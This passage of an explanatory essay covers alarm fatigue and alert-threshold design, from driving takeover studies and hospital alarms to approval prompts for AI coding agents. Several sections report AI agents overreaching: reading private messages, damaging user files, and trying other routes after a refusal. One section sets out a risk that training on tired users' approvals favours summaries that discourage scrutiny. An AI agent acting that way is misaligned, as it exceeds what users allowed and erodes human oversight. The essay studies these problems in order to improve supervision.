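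The German vehicle-inspection company DEKRA and the Technical University of Dresden studied takeover requests on a test track. DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) reports that 49 people spent 40 minutes in a car that appeared to drive itself. A safety driver in the passenger seat actually controlled it with a joystick hidden behind a partition. The participants read or worked on e-mails. After several uneventful laps, some got a takeover request with no apparent cause, while the others got one with a "sensor malfunction" message. That message is the closest thing to a low-confidence alert in these driving studies, because it reported a fault in the car's own equipment.

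After the unexplained request, participants spent about 44% of their time looking at the traffic and the controls, up from 35%. The explained request had a similar effect, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how much their trust fell. A first false request seems to work like a true one, by reminding people that they may have to take over.

A few minutes later, the car drifted slowly into the oncoming lane without any warning, and despite the extra watching, no participant took over in time. Six recovered the car when it was already partly in the other lane, and 40 reacted too late or not at all. By contrast, when the car had requested a takeover, participants had their hands on the wheel after 5.1 seconds on average.

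The same two institutions had found a similar contrast in an earlier track study with 36 people. According to TU Dresden's *Automated driving* (2022), drivers took over successfully after a false request whether they had been watching the road or using a tablet. When the car failed to warn them of a critical situation, between 58% and 89% of takeovers failed in the tablet group, depending on the situation, and between 24% and 61% in the group watching the road. The Dresden researchers were therefore much more worried about misses than about false requests. That is reasonable for a driver's first false request, but the result does not show how the same driver would respond after many of them.

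### Why a few false requests may do little harm

Driving experiments rarely include many false requests. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) describes a typical design with eight takeover requests. To reduce trust in one group, the researchers made four of the eight requests false. The students in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues had 32 false alerts in 80 trials, and they became much slower to respond.

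A simple calculation shows why the number matters. Suppose a driver starts with the confidence of someone who has seen ten requests, nine of them true, and then gives each new request equal weight.

| Requests the driver has received | Share the driver now expects to be true |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One, which was false | 82% |
| Eight, of which four were false | 72% |
| 100, of which 92 were false | 15% |

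If the driver thinks that ignoring a true request is four times as bad as taking over needlessly, the break-even point is 20%. This driver would still respond after one or four false requests, as in the experiments, but would stop before the hundredth. The starting confidence is invented, and a driver who began less sure would stop sooner. But a study that gives each person one false request has little chance of finding a cry-wolf effect, even if the effect would be strong in daily use.

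Taking over also takes little effort in these experiments. The driver holds the wheel for a few seconds and goes back to the tablet, while ignoring a true request could lead to a simulated crash. Drivers can also look up and see whether there is an obstacle. A false request may even prepare them for the next one, because they have just had their hands on the wheel. This would offset some of the distrust, and might explain why the drivers in the simulator were slightly faster after a false request, if that difference was real.

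Someone who oversees a single car that seldom needs help might take years to receive a hundred requests. A remote agent who serves a whole fleet, or a programmer who works with an AI agent, could receive that many much sooner.

### Approval prompts in a coding agent

Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it originally stopped to ask for approval before running a command or changing a file. The type of action triggered these requests, so a routine command could require approval even when the agent was almost certainly right.

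Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

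The decline is consistent with alarm fatigue, but it explains only a small part of the failure. If all the testers had refused at the early rate of 17%, about 179 would have caught the command instead of 143, and more than 870 would still have approved it. Some testers may have picked up the habit of clicking "approve" in earlier work with such tools. Others may have had little reason to read the prompts, since they wanted to finish the task and any damage would have affected only a test environment.

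Even the decline is hard to interpret without knowing how the vendor chose when the dangerous command would appear. Testers who clicked quickly from the start would have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have contained more of them.

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. A reviewer who read every prompt would also approve 97% of them if 97% of the commands were acceptable, so neither figure proves carelessness. The experiment is more informative because the researchers knew the right answer to the prompt they had planted.

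The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't agree to everything. They may read plans more carefully because plans come less often and are written in ordinary language. But they may also have more reasons to reject a plan, since even a safe one can solve the wrong problem or be worse than an alternative they have thought of. It is unknown how much of the gap between 3% and 39% comes from greater attention and how much from more frequent disagreement.

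Many users have turned off some or all of the prompts. By Anthropic's count, 62% had used a mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which give it direct control of the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Users who turn off prompts also miss the ones for dangerous commands, just as an aircrew that has silenced its terrain alarm misses real warnings.

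These results are only loosely comparable to low-confidence alerts. A prompt that appears whenever an agent wants to run a command doesn't indicate whether that command is more likely to be wrong than the last. If prompts appeared only when the agent was unsure, there would be fewer of them and a larger share would deserve a refusal, so people might read them more carefully. The 13.6% figure could also be too high or too low for real work, because the setting was artificial. Programmers might take more care with their own files than with a test environment, or less care when a deadline is close and nobody is evaluating them.

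Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was replacing most of these prompts with an automated check. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Fewer prompts, but no more refusals

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested something closer to a low-confidence alert. People without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages. One group of 34 had to approve or deny every action. For another group of 44, a language model approved eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the tasks.

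The model's screening raised the share of prompts that concerned an overreaching action from 39% to 70%. The group with screening approved 46% of these actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. The difference may be due to chance, but if needless prompts were the main reason for careless approval, the group with screening should have refused more of them.

The whole session took about 11 minutes, so fatigue had little time to develop. The participants seem to have judged each action by its content. Across the two groups, 86% approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which was not part of the task, while only 26% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. Yan classed an action as overreach if the task did not include it, even if the participant wanted it, and a traveller may be glad of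 the phone call. If people don't share the designer's definition of overreach, screening can make prompts more accurate by that definition without making people refuse more of them.

A third group could set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that came up for a decision. Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control, so a supervisor's sense of control is poor evidence that approval requests are catching errors.

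Approval prompts sometimes don't give users the information they need to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of AI agents damaging files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without prompts. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the files, and a short command can start a long script that does almost anything. Some reports belong to both groups. The sample contains only cases of damage, so it does not show how often prompts prevented it. People who cannot tell what they are approving gain nothing by paying attention, so uninformative prompts probably encourage the habit of approving everything.

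*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust. People may approve out of habit or fatigue, or because they need to get on with their work. Agents also look for another way to do the task after a refusal, so refusing a request may lead to another one.

### Whether supervision weakens the supervisor

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that better prompts alone will not solve this problem, because supervising an agent weakens the abilities needed to supervise it. People who hand over a task get less practice at it and lose track of what is happening, so they find it harder to judge the agent's next request. The argument extends the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, which is that the more a machine does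 by itself, the less prepared its operator is for the rare case that needs a person.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the problem could make itself worse. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and train the next version accordingly. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour confident summaries that discourage scrutiny. They present this as a risk, not as something observed in a deployed agent.

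Proposed remedies include having users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, and letting the agent finish a unit of work so that users can review related actions together. Employers could also provide breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have people regularly do the work without AI. However, users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent requires the user to authorise actions while following a plan that is still unfolding. This is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't show that supervisors get steadily worse. Much of their evidence is users' own accounts and studies of other kinds of AI use, including one of brain activity during essay writing. None of it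 tracks how well the same people catch an agent's errors over months.

Anthropic's experiment doesn't settle the question either. Testers are unlikely to lose their programming skill within a session, so the drop from 17% to 5% seems more likely to come from fatigue or habit. The starting rate could have been low because the testers had already lost skills or habits of checking, or because they didn't care about the test environment.

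The two explanations point to different remedies. If the main problem is the number of prompts, reducing it should help people pay attention again fairly soon. If people lose skill and awareness because the agent does the work, removing most of the prompts could leave them even less prepared for the few that remain. Mitchell and colleagues do not object to cutting prompts as such. They favour limits within which an agent can act freely, and automatic checks where no judgement is necessary.

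*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats human approval of every action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions, and recommends requiring human decisions when an action is risky, sensitive or hard to reverse. This would remove many needless prompts, but it would not alert people when an agent has low confidence. For example, an agent would go ahead with a minor, reversible change even if it was probably wrong, and would wait for approval of a deletion even if it was almost certainly right.

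### When many machines request help at once

In all these experiments, each person supervised one machine. Waymo's remote agents serve a whole fleet, and the San Francisco power cut made many of the cars request help at once.

Waymo told the California regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm, so the 1,593 long stops include repeated stops by the same cars. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours, before requests surged in the evening.

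A queue can produce this sudden change without anyone becoming less willing to answer. Suppose 70 agents each take half a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If 800 cars each send a request every 20 minutes, about 40 arrive per minute and the agents have plenty of time. If each car instead sent one after every four minutes of driving, up to 200 would arrive per minute and a queue would form. Because waiting cars send no new requests, the queue would stop growing when the average wait for an answer reached about 1.7 minutes. At one request for every two minutes of driving, the wait would be about 3.7 minutes. These rates are invented, and Waymo's agents also had cars in other cities to help, but the example shows how a fleet can run smoothly for hours and then slow down sharply once requests exceed the agents' capacity.

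The delays also affected people outside the company. At a city hearing in March 2026, the head of San Francisco's emergency department said that her staff had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and had spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo also blamed the surge in requests for slow answers on the hotline. It also says that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires.

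An operator that staffs for the average number of requests in effect assumes that cars get into difficulty independently of one another, which isn't true during a power cut. A power cut also makes many requests redundant, because once agents know that signals are dark across a district, they learn very little from another car's report of a dark signal. They may still need to check whether that junction is safe to cross.

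Waymo can now mark a whole region as blacked out instead of answering each car separately. Its product director, Chinmay Jain, said that cars at dark signals in such an outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (quoted in Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This should prevent the same backlog, but it also removes a human check when a car misreads a junction. Waymo cannot always tell whether an agent's help was necessary, so it is hard to know how many errors those checks were preventing.

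## Setting the alert threshold

For each decision an automated system makes, a detector can estimate the probability *p* that the decision is wrong. The designer then has to choose how high *p* must be before the supervisor gets an alert. The standard rule compares expected costs in the same way as a supervisor deciding whether an alert is worth answering, but it uses *p* instead of the alert's positive predictive value (PPV). If C_false is the cost of an alert on a sound decision, mostly the supervisor's time, and C_miss is the cost of silence about a wrong one, alerting is cheaper when

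*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) applies this rule to computer-security alerts. It treats a missed attack as ten times as bad as a needless investigation, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 9%. If a miss is a hundred times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/101, or about 1%.

At a threshold of 1%, the weakest alerts will be false 99 times in 100. Other alerts will be more likely to be true, but where errors are rare, most alerts will still be false. In the earlier example, a machine made 10,000 decisions and got 50 wrong, and the detector flagged 45 of the errors along with 498 correct decisions. Expected cost can justify each of those 543 alerts individually, but the supervisor still gets about eleven false alerts for every true one.

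A designer needs a model of the detector to predict what other thresholds would do in this example. The usual choice is the equal-variance normal model, in which the detector gives every decision a score. The scores of sound decisions follow a bell curve, and those of wrong decisions follow another of the same width, centred on a higher score. The detector's sensitivity is the distance between the two centres, in standard deviations. Here the 5% false-alarm rate puts the threshold 1.64 standard deviations above the centre for sound decisions, and the 90% hit rate puts it 1.28 below the centre for wrong ones, so the sensitivity is their sum, about 2.9. At a fixed sensitivity, the threshold determines both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

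Under this model, a wrong decision is about 1.7 times as likely as a sound one to produce a score exactly at the present threshold. The prior odds of an error are 1 to 199, so the probability of an error at the threshold is about 0.85%. Under the expected-cost rule, this threshold is optimal if a miss is about 117 times as costly as a false alert, so the liberal setting in the example is close to optimal for a ratio of 100.

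The rule works only if the estimates are calibrated. Chowdhury and Tanvir correct their classifiers' scores before applying the rule, and they report that it cut losses by orders of magnitude on a standard set of network records. But their analysts were simulated and escalated every alert above a fixed score, however many there were, so the study could not show whether people would keep up with the extra alerts.

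### When the response depends on the threshold

The expected-cost rule treats an alert as if it corrected the error by itself, but a supervisor has to respond to it. The rule still gives the best threshold if supervisors answer the same share of alerts at every threshold. If they always answered 60%, the benefit of true alerts and the time spent on false ones would both be 60% of what they would be if every alert were answered, so the best threshold would not change. The rule goes wrong when a lower threshold makes supervisors less willing or able to answer.

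Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the person and the alarm mathematically as two imperfect detectors that watch the same process and partly share the same noise. In their model, the person looks closely only after the alarm sounds. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the best detection and false-alarm rates for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold does not give the best combined performance, because that depends heavily on how the person monitors. They recommended taking the operator's workload into account when setting the threshold, and expected large gains from doing so.

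Suppose the designer in the 10,000-decision example raises the threshold until half the alerts are true. The expected-cost rule would recommend this setting only if a miss were about four times as bad as a false alert.

| | Liberal threshold | Conservative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 543 | 56 |
| True alerts | 45 | 28 |
| Errors with no alert | 5 | 22 |
| Errors handled if the supervisor checks every alert | 45 | 28 |
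| Errors handled if the supervisor matches probabilities | 4 | 14 |

The liberal threshold is clearly better if the supervisor checks every alert. But a supervisor who matches probabilities will answer only about 8% of the liberal threshold's alerts, and so handle about 4 of the 45 errors it catches. The same supervisor would answer half of the conservative threshold's alerts and handle 14 errors.

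Few people match probabilities exactly. In the chemical-plant experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students answered about 16% of alarms when 10% were true and about half when 50% were true. At those rates, supervisors in the example would handle about 7 errors with the liberal threshold and 14 with the conservative one. However, the students couldn't check whether an alarm was true, so they had more reason to ignore it than many supervisors would.

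The designer doesn't need to know exactly how people will respond, only how much their response will differ between the two settings. The liberal threshold leads to more handled errors if

45 × (share of liberal alerts answered) > 28 × (share of conservative alerts answered)

The liberal threshold is better only if supervisors' response rate to its alerts is more than about 62% (28/45) of their response rate to the conservative threshold's alerts. If they would answer 90% of the conservative alerts, they must answer at least 56% of the liberal ones. This comparison ignores the time they spend on false alerts. If a miss is a hundred times as bad as a needless check, including that time raises the break-even ratio from 62% to about 70%.

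Raising the threshold has limited benefit. If the supervisor matches probabilities, no threshold in this example leads to more than about 15 handled errors out of 50, because above a certain point a higher threshold removes true alerts faster than it makes the remaining ones more credible. Persuading the same supervisor to check all 56 conservative alerts would double handled errors from 14 to 28, so the supervisor's habits can matter as much as the threshold.

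An experiment in computer security comes close to the case in which people check everything. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), participants classified simulated intrusion alarms as true or false. In one group 50% of the alarms were false, and in the other 86%. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they recognised true alarms. But the median participant in the group with more false alarms took 40% longer, and their precision, the share of alarms they called true that were true, was 47% lower.

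Base rates alone could explain that fall in precision, even if participants' judgement did not get worse. Someone who accepts 80% of true alarms and 20% of false ones will have a precision of 80% if half the alarms are false, and 39% if 86% are. The clearer harm is lost time. The participants' task was to classify every alarm, whereas many supervisors answer alerts in between other work.

Lack of time can be reason enough to reject the liberal threshold. If a check takes one minute, 543 alerts need about nine hours and 56 need less than one, so a designer cannot assume that one person overseeing the 10,000 decisions in a single shift will check every liberal alert. Even when there is enough time on average, workload varies. In the unmanned-aircraft experiment, student pilots using a false-alert-prone aid caught every failure when they were not busy, but fewer than half when they were. Designers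 should therefore estimate response rates for both busy and quiet periods before choosing a setting.

### Other ways to cut false alerts

A higher threshold removes false alerts by giving up true ones. Several other methods can offer a better exchange, but each has a price.

Better discrimination reduces both kinds of error. To keep the 90% hit rate in the example while making half the alerts true, the designer would have to raise the detector's sensitivity from about 2.9 to 3.9, moving the two bell curves a third further apart. That usually requires new information, such as another sensor or a second program that makes the same decision in a different way. But new information can help less than expected. Xu and Sankar, who use microphones to detect vehicles hidden behind buildings, added a measure of how quickly the sound was growing louder. The system then detected one more of the 42 vehicles,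 raising the detection rate from 88% to 90%, but it also gave one more false alarm. These changes are little evidence of better discrimination.

#### Waiting for the condition to last

A persistence delay holds back the alert until the condition has lasted for a set time. In the Dutch newborn unit, half of the alarms for low blood oxygen lasted ten seconds or less, so a ten-second delay would have removed about half of them. But when no nurse was in the room, those who responded typically took 55 seconds to arrive. With the delay, they would arrive 65 seconds after the oxygen first fell below the limit, and very premature infants may be harmed by shortages of more than a minute. The hospital would have to weigh the later arrival against any gain from nurses responding to a larger share of the remaining alarms.

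Xu and Sankar measured this trade-off. An existing detector warned of all 42 hidden vehicles in their test, on average 2.29 seconds before the vehicle came into view, but gave 350 false alarms an hour. When a warning required sustained evidence, false alarms fell to 185 an hour, but detection fell to 88% (five missed vehicles) and the average warning time fell to 1.88 seconds. A driver might accept losing 0.4 seconds of warning, but missing five vehicles is more serious.

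Delays work best when false readings are brief and independent of one another. If 5% of a sensor's readings are false and the readings are independent, three consecutive readings will all be false only about once in 8,000 times. False readings from a dirty camera lens may continue for hours, so a delay of a few seconds will remove almost none of them. A delay also can't help a program that classifies an X-ray once, because waiting won't change its estimate.

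#### Separate levels for on and off

When a reading hovers near the threshold, an alert can start and stop many times in a few minutes. Process engineers call this chattering, and they can prevent it by setting the level that turns the alert on higher than the level that turns it off. Suppose a sensor-disagreement warning comes on when two airspeed readings differ by 10 knots. If the difference drifts between 9 and 11 knots, the crew may get a dozen warnings about the same problem. They get only one if the warning stays on until the difference falls below 7 knots.

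One drawback is that the warning now stays on at a difference of 8 knots, which would not have been enough to set it off. A crew that looks at the readings at that moment may think the warning is false. The sound also won't start again if the difference drops to 8 knots and then rises to 15, so the display needs another way to show that the problem is getting worse. The method removes only repeats, so the crew still gets the first warning even if it was needless.

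#### Suppressing alerts by context

Designers can also silence alerts in situations where they are known to be unnecessary. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018) asked 30 nurses and nursing assistants in a hospital simulator to look after three mannequins, one of them connected to a monitor. Half got the manufacturer's settings, which produced 18 alarms, and half got settings adapted to the patient's condition, which produced 11. None of the seven removed alarms required action, so the share of alarms requiring action rose from 44% to 73%.

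Participants addressed 69% of the alarms with the default settings and 87% with the adapted ones. They also made fewer mistakes and reported a somewhat lower workload. But the percentages include both needless and necessary alarms. On average, participants addressed about 12 alarms with the default settings and between 9 and 10 with the adapted ones, so the higher percentage does not prove that they addressed more of the eight necessary alarms. The researchers also knew in advance which alarms were needless. On a real ward, someone has to predict this, and a patient's condition can change after they adjust the settings.

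Technicians suppressed nuisance alarms from the altitude warning at Guam across an area that included the airport, which shows how dangerous a bad prediction can be. It is safer to vary the threshold with the context and never silence the alert completely. In the earlier example, 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions took place in heavy rain and included 30 of the 50 errors. If the detector takes the rain into account and alerts whenever the probability of an error exceeds 1%, it will need less evidence in rain and more in other weather. Under the normal model, it would catch about 46 errors with about 350 false alerts, compared with 45 errors and 498 false alerts for the single threshold.

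This improvement does not reduce the total number of errors caught, but it changes which ones are missed. In rain the alert would catch 29 of the 30 errors, up from 27, while in other weather it would catch about 17 of the 20, down from 18. It would also sound on about 14% of correct decisions in rain, so a supervisor who works mainly in bad weather would get more false alerts than before. The designer also needs reliable error rates for each condition. If the machine starts making more mistakes in dry weather after an update, the alert will miss some of them because of the higher threshold there.

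#### Limiting false alerts per hour

Some designers set a limit on false alerts based on how many a person can tolerate, then choose the most sensitive setting within that limit. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. Designers who use it don't have to state how much worse a miss is than a false alert, which may be hard to do when a miss could kill someone. But their choice of limit still implies a judgment about this, because a stricter limit means more missed errors.

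Xu and Sankar used this approach, limiting the share of short stretches of hazard-free recording that could trigger the alarm. They also converted each limit into false alarms per hour, which is the figure a driver would notice. A limit of 1% led to 58 false alarms an hour, 2% to 107 and 5% to 262. Even the 1% limit led to about one false alarm a minute because an hour contains so many short stretches. A designer who approved a "1% false-alarm rate" without this conversion might expect far fewer alarms.

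The hourly rates are very uncertain because the test contained only about six minutes of hazard-free recording. The rates of 58, 107 and 262 an hour come from 6, 11 and 27 alarms, and Xu and Sankar give a 95% interval of 19 to 214 for the rate of 107. These recordings also came from a parked car. When the car was moving, its own noise interfered, and the system with the 2% limit detected only 29% of the hidden vehicles.

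When a supervisor checks individual decisions, the designer can base the threshold on the time available. If the supervisor can check 100 of the 10,000 decisions, the designer can raise the threshold until it produces about 100 alerts. Under the normal model, 34 of these would be true and 16 errors would get no alert. This is a sensible way to choose an initial setting, but it becomes dangerous if the software enforces the limit every day by showing only the 100 most suspicious decisions. If the machine failed far more often than usual one day, the supervisor would still see 100 alerts and might not realise that anything had changed. A separate warning when the number of suppressed alerts jumps would reduce this risk.

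### Letting supervisors choose

The evidence suggests that supervisors who set their own alert threshold usually adjust it in the right direction but by the wrong amount. The argument for letting them set it is that they know how busy they are and which alerts they find useful.

Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, tested this with 72 engineering students. The students accepted or rejected products guided only by a red or green light, and could move the threshold for the red light after every ten products. The chance of a fault was either 15% or 85%. In some batches students lost 120 points for a missed fault and 50 for a needless rejection, and in others these penalties were reversed. All the students saw the chance of a fault and the penalties on the screen. One group also saw the light's PPV and its negative predictive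 value (NPV) at each possible threshold, and another saw the hit and false-alarm rates.

When the costs changed, students moved their thresholds by less than a third of the optimal amount, whichever information they had. They adapted much better to the chance of a fault if they could see the predictive values. Students who saw these values lost an average of 8.7 points per product, compared with 9.9 for those who saw hit and false-alarm rates and 11.8 for those who saw neither. Only the difference between 8.7 and 11.8 was statistically significant. A second experiment with 57 students gave a similar ranking.

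Students often said they chose a threshold by aiming for about 95% on one measure and 85% on the other. This rule of thumb worked reasonably well when faults were common, but it would work badly for most reliability alerts. If only 0.5% of decisions are wrong, the NPV is 99.5% even if the alert never sounds, so a target of 95% gives no guidance. A supervisor who raised the threshold until 95% of alerts were true would catch only about 8 of the 50 errors in the 10,000-decision example. The screen would show high predictive values at that setting, but showing how many alerts to expect in a shift and how many errors will be missed would be more useful.

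Botzer and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lehto and colleagues (1998) in which people who adjusted a threshold themselves did almost as well as those whose system adjusted it optimally. Yet they moved it in the wrong direction in about 30% of their adjustments. A small average loss can therefore hide some poor choices, which matter more if a bad setting stays in place for months.

Meyer and Sheridan (2017) write in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* that users struggle to find the right setting because they react strongly to false alarms and have trouble collecting the information they need. Both problems are likely to be worse with reliability alerts. Each false alert interrupts the supervisor, but an error that occurs without triggering an alert may be discovered weeks later or never. Supervisors therefore see many more reasons to raise the threshold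 than to lower it.

People also misjudge false alarms when they compare systems on paper. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026), 207 participants risked losing $20 if they drew a black ball, but could pay $5 for protection. They then stated how much they would pay for warnings with various error rates. When the chance of a black ball is 10%, adding one percentage point to the false-positive rate reduces a warning's value three times as much as adding one to the false-negative rate, because there are nine times as many chances to pay for needless protection. Participants did not fully allow for this. They seemed to treat the two kinds of error as interchangeable, and paid too much for poor warnings and too little for good ones.

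This seems to conflict with the strong reaction to false alarms that Meyer and Sheridan describe, but the people in this experiment were judging a specification, while supervisors are actually interrupted by the alarms. A manager might therefore buy an alert with too high a false-alarm rate, and the staff who use it might later raise the threshold too far or switch the alert off. Ugarov and colleagues cite the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where a gas blowout killed 11 workers in 2010. The crew had switched off the general safety alarm so that false alarms would not wake people at night, which may have added to the death toll.

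One experiment is more favourable to user control. In *Using warning systems with adaptable thresholds*, Wiczorek and Zirk (2019) compared a fixed, liberal alarm with an adjustable one in a simulated computer-security task. People with the adjustable alarm trusted it more, complied with it more often, reported less workload and performed better. They generally chose conservative thresholds, and those more willing to take financial risks chose higher ones.

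People with the adjustable alarm may have benefited from more accurate alarms rather than from having control. They usually raised the threshold, which made their alarms more often true, and a fixed conservative alarm might have worked just as well. A comparison group with such an alarm would have helped to separate these explanations. Wiczorek and Zirk recommend adjustable thresholds for less safety-critical work such as computer security. The link with risk-taking supports that restriction, because passengers in an automated car should not be less protected when the agent on duty likes taking risks.

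A reasonable compromise is to let supervisors adjust the threshold within limits the designer sets, and to record each change. If many supervisors move it to the upper limit, the designer learns that the alert goes off too often for the time they have, and can look for better information or more staff before raising the limit.

### The objection that conservative alerts miss too much

A conservative threshold is hard to defend after an accident. In the 10,000-decision example, it misses 22 errors, 17 of which the liberal threshold would have caught. If one of those 17 kills someone, investigators can trace the missing alert to the designer's choice of threshold.

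The collision-alert experiment by Wickens and Colcombe also supports the objection, since student pilots did better at their other task when the alert had a lower threshold. However, more than 70% of the alerts were true even at that threshold. The result supports a low threshold for common events, but it cannot justify one that produces eleven false alerts for every true one.

A liberal threshold may protect the designer better than it protects the public. If the supervisor ignores an alert, the error goes uncorrected, but the log will record that the machine gave a warning, and the supervisor may get the blame. A designer who has measured how often supervisors respond at both a liberal and a conservative threshold can show whether the conservative one leads to more handled errors. Without such measurements, the claim that people would have ignored a more liberal alert is only a guess, and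 investigators would have good reason to doubt it.

The objection is weaker for conditions that build up over time, because a higher threshold may delay the alert without preventing it. Suppose two airspeed readings drift apart by one knot a minute and the difference becomes dangerous at 40 knots. A warning at 5 knots leaves the crew 35 minutes, and one at 20 knots leaves 20 minutes, ample time to compare the readings with a third instrument. If the readings diverge by ten knots a second, the same warnings leave 3.5 and 2 seconds. The designer therefore has to consider the fastest plausible failure and how long people need to check the alert and respond.

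Waiting can also make the alert more accurate. Xu and Sankar found that a stretch of recording with a hidden vehicle scored higher than one without any hazard 70% of the time across all the stretches before the vehicle came into view, but 92% of the time in the last second. When they tightened the limit from 5% to 2%, false alarms fell from 262 an hour to 107, and the average warning came about half a second later. The stricter setting also missed two more of the 42 vehicles.

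An error in reading an X-ray does not build up in this way, because the program decides only once. If the score is below the threshold, there may be no later reading to trigger an alert before treatment begins. For one-time decisions like this, every error below a conservative threshold is a miss, and the only good reason to accept those misses is evidence that supervisors will respond to the remaining alerts much more often.

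## Replacing one alarm with graded likelihood levels

An ordinary, or binary, alarm is either silent or sounding. Because it has a single threshold, its designer has to choose between an alert that misses many errors and one that is usually false. A likelihood alarm has several thresholds. The lowest is set so that few errors go without an alert, and the higher ones sort the alerts by how likely they are to be true. For example, a program that reads X-rays might mark some images yellow for "possible error" and a few red for "probable error".

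Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed graded likelihood alarms in 1988. Their participants did a tracking task while deciding whether four numbers on a display came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition, and a simulated monitoring system showed them how likely a signal was. The graded display could help people divide their attention between the tasks without necessarily adding to their load. According to Wickens and Colcombe, it improved decisions about the numbers when tracking was difficult, but not tracking itself. The experiment had only four participants, so it was more of a demonstration than a test. It also used one of its four levels to separate uncertain cases from safe ones when a single alarm would have stayed silent, whereas most later designs add levels only to the alerts.

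In the earlier example, a machine makes 10,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A liberal alert flags 543 decisions, 45 of them wrong. Under the same normal model, two extra thresholds would divide those alerts into graded levels as follows.

| Level | Decisions | Wrong decisions | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 56 | 28 | 50% |
| Amber | 44 | 6 | 14% |
| Yellow | 443 | 11 | 2.5% |
| No alert | 9,457 | 5 | 0.05% |

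A supervisor with time for 56 checks could find 28 errors by checking the red alerts, and one with time for 100 could find 34 by checking the amber alerts too. If all 543 alerts looked alike, 56 checks would find about five errors and 100 about eight. Graded alerts help because they give the supervisor information that a binary alarm doesn't show, even though the detector itself is no better.

The table also shows the risk. Eleven errors get a yellow alert, but a supervisor who checks yellow alerts will find nothing wrong in 39 of every 40.

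### Answering alarms and ignoring warnings

Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, gave 30 students a tracking task and a fuel-management task while an alarm system monitored two simulated engines. To answer an alarm, students turned to a second screen to check the oil temperature and pressure. In one half-hour session, a binary alarm sounded 100 times, and 18 of those alarms were true. In the other, a likelihood alarm gave the same number of true and false alerts but split them into two levels: 16 read "danger" (14 true) and 84 read "warning" (four true). The experimenters told the students these figures beforehand.

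With the binary alarm, students answered 56% of true alarms and 54% of false ones, as expected given that the two looked and sounded the same. With the likelihood alarm, they answered 80% of true alerts and 27% of false ones. That works out to about four missed faults per session instead of eight, and about 22 needless checks instead of 44. The response rate to true alerts improved more when the other tasks were demanding.

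A simpler alarm might have done even better. The "danger" alerts alone covered 14 of the 18 faults (78%), so students could have got almost the same result by answering only those. A binary alarm set at the upper threshold would also have missed four faults, but students who answered it every time would have made only two needless checks. Bustamante and Bliss did not test such an alarm, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the lower level was worth having.

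In Clark and Bustamante (2008), *Enhancing decision making by implementing likelihood alarm technology in integrated displays*, 40 students did similar tasks with engine malfunctions that were either rare (10%) or common (90%). Likelihood levels did not affect students' overall willingness to respond, but they made decisions about which alarms to answer more accurate, especially when malfunctions were rare. This is encouraging for reliability alerts, although 10% is still much higher than the error rate of most automation worth using.

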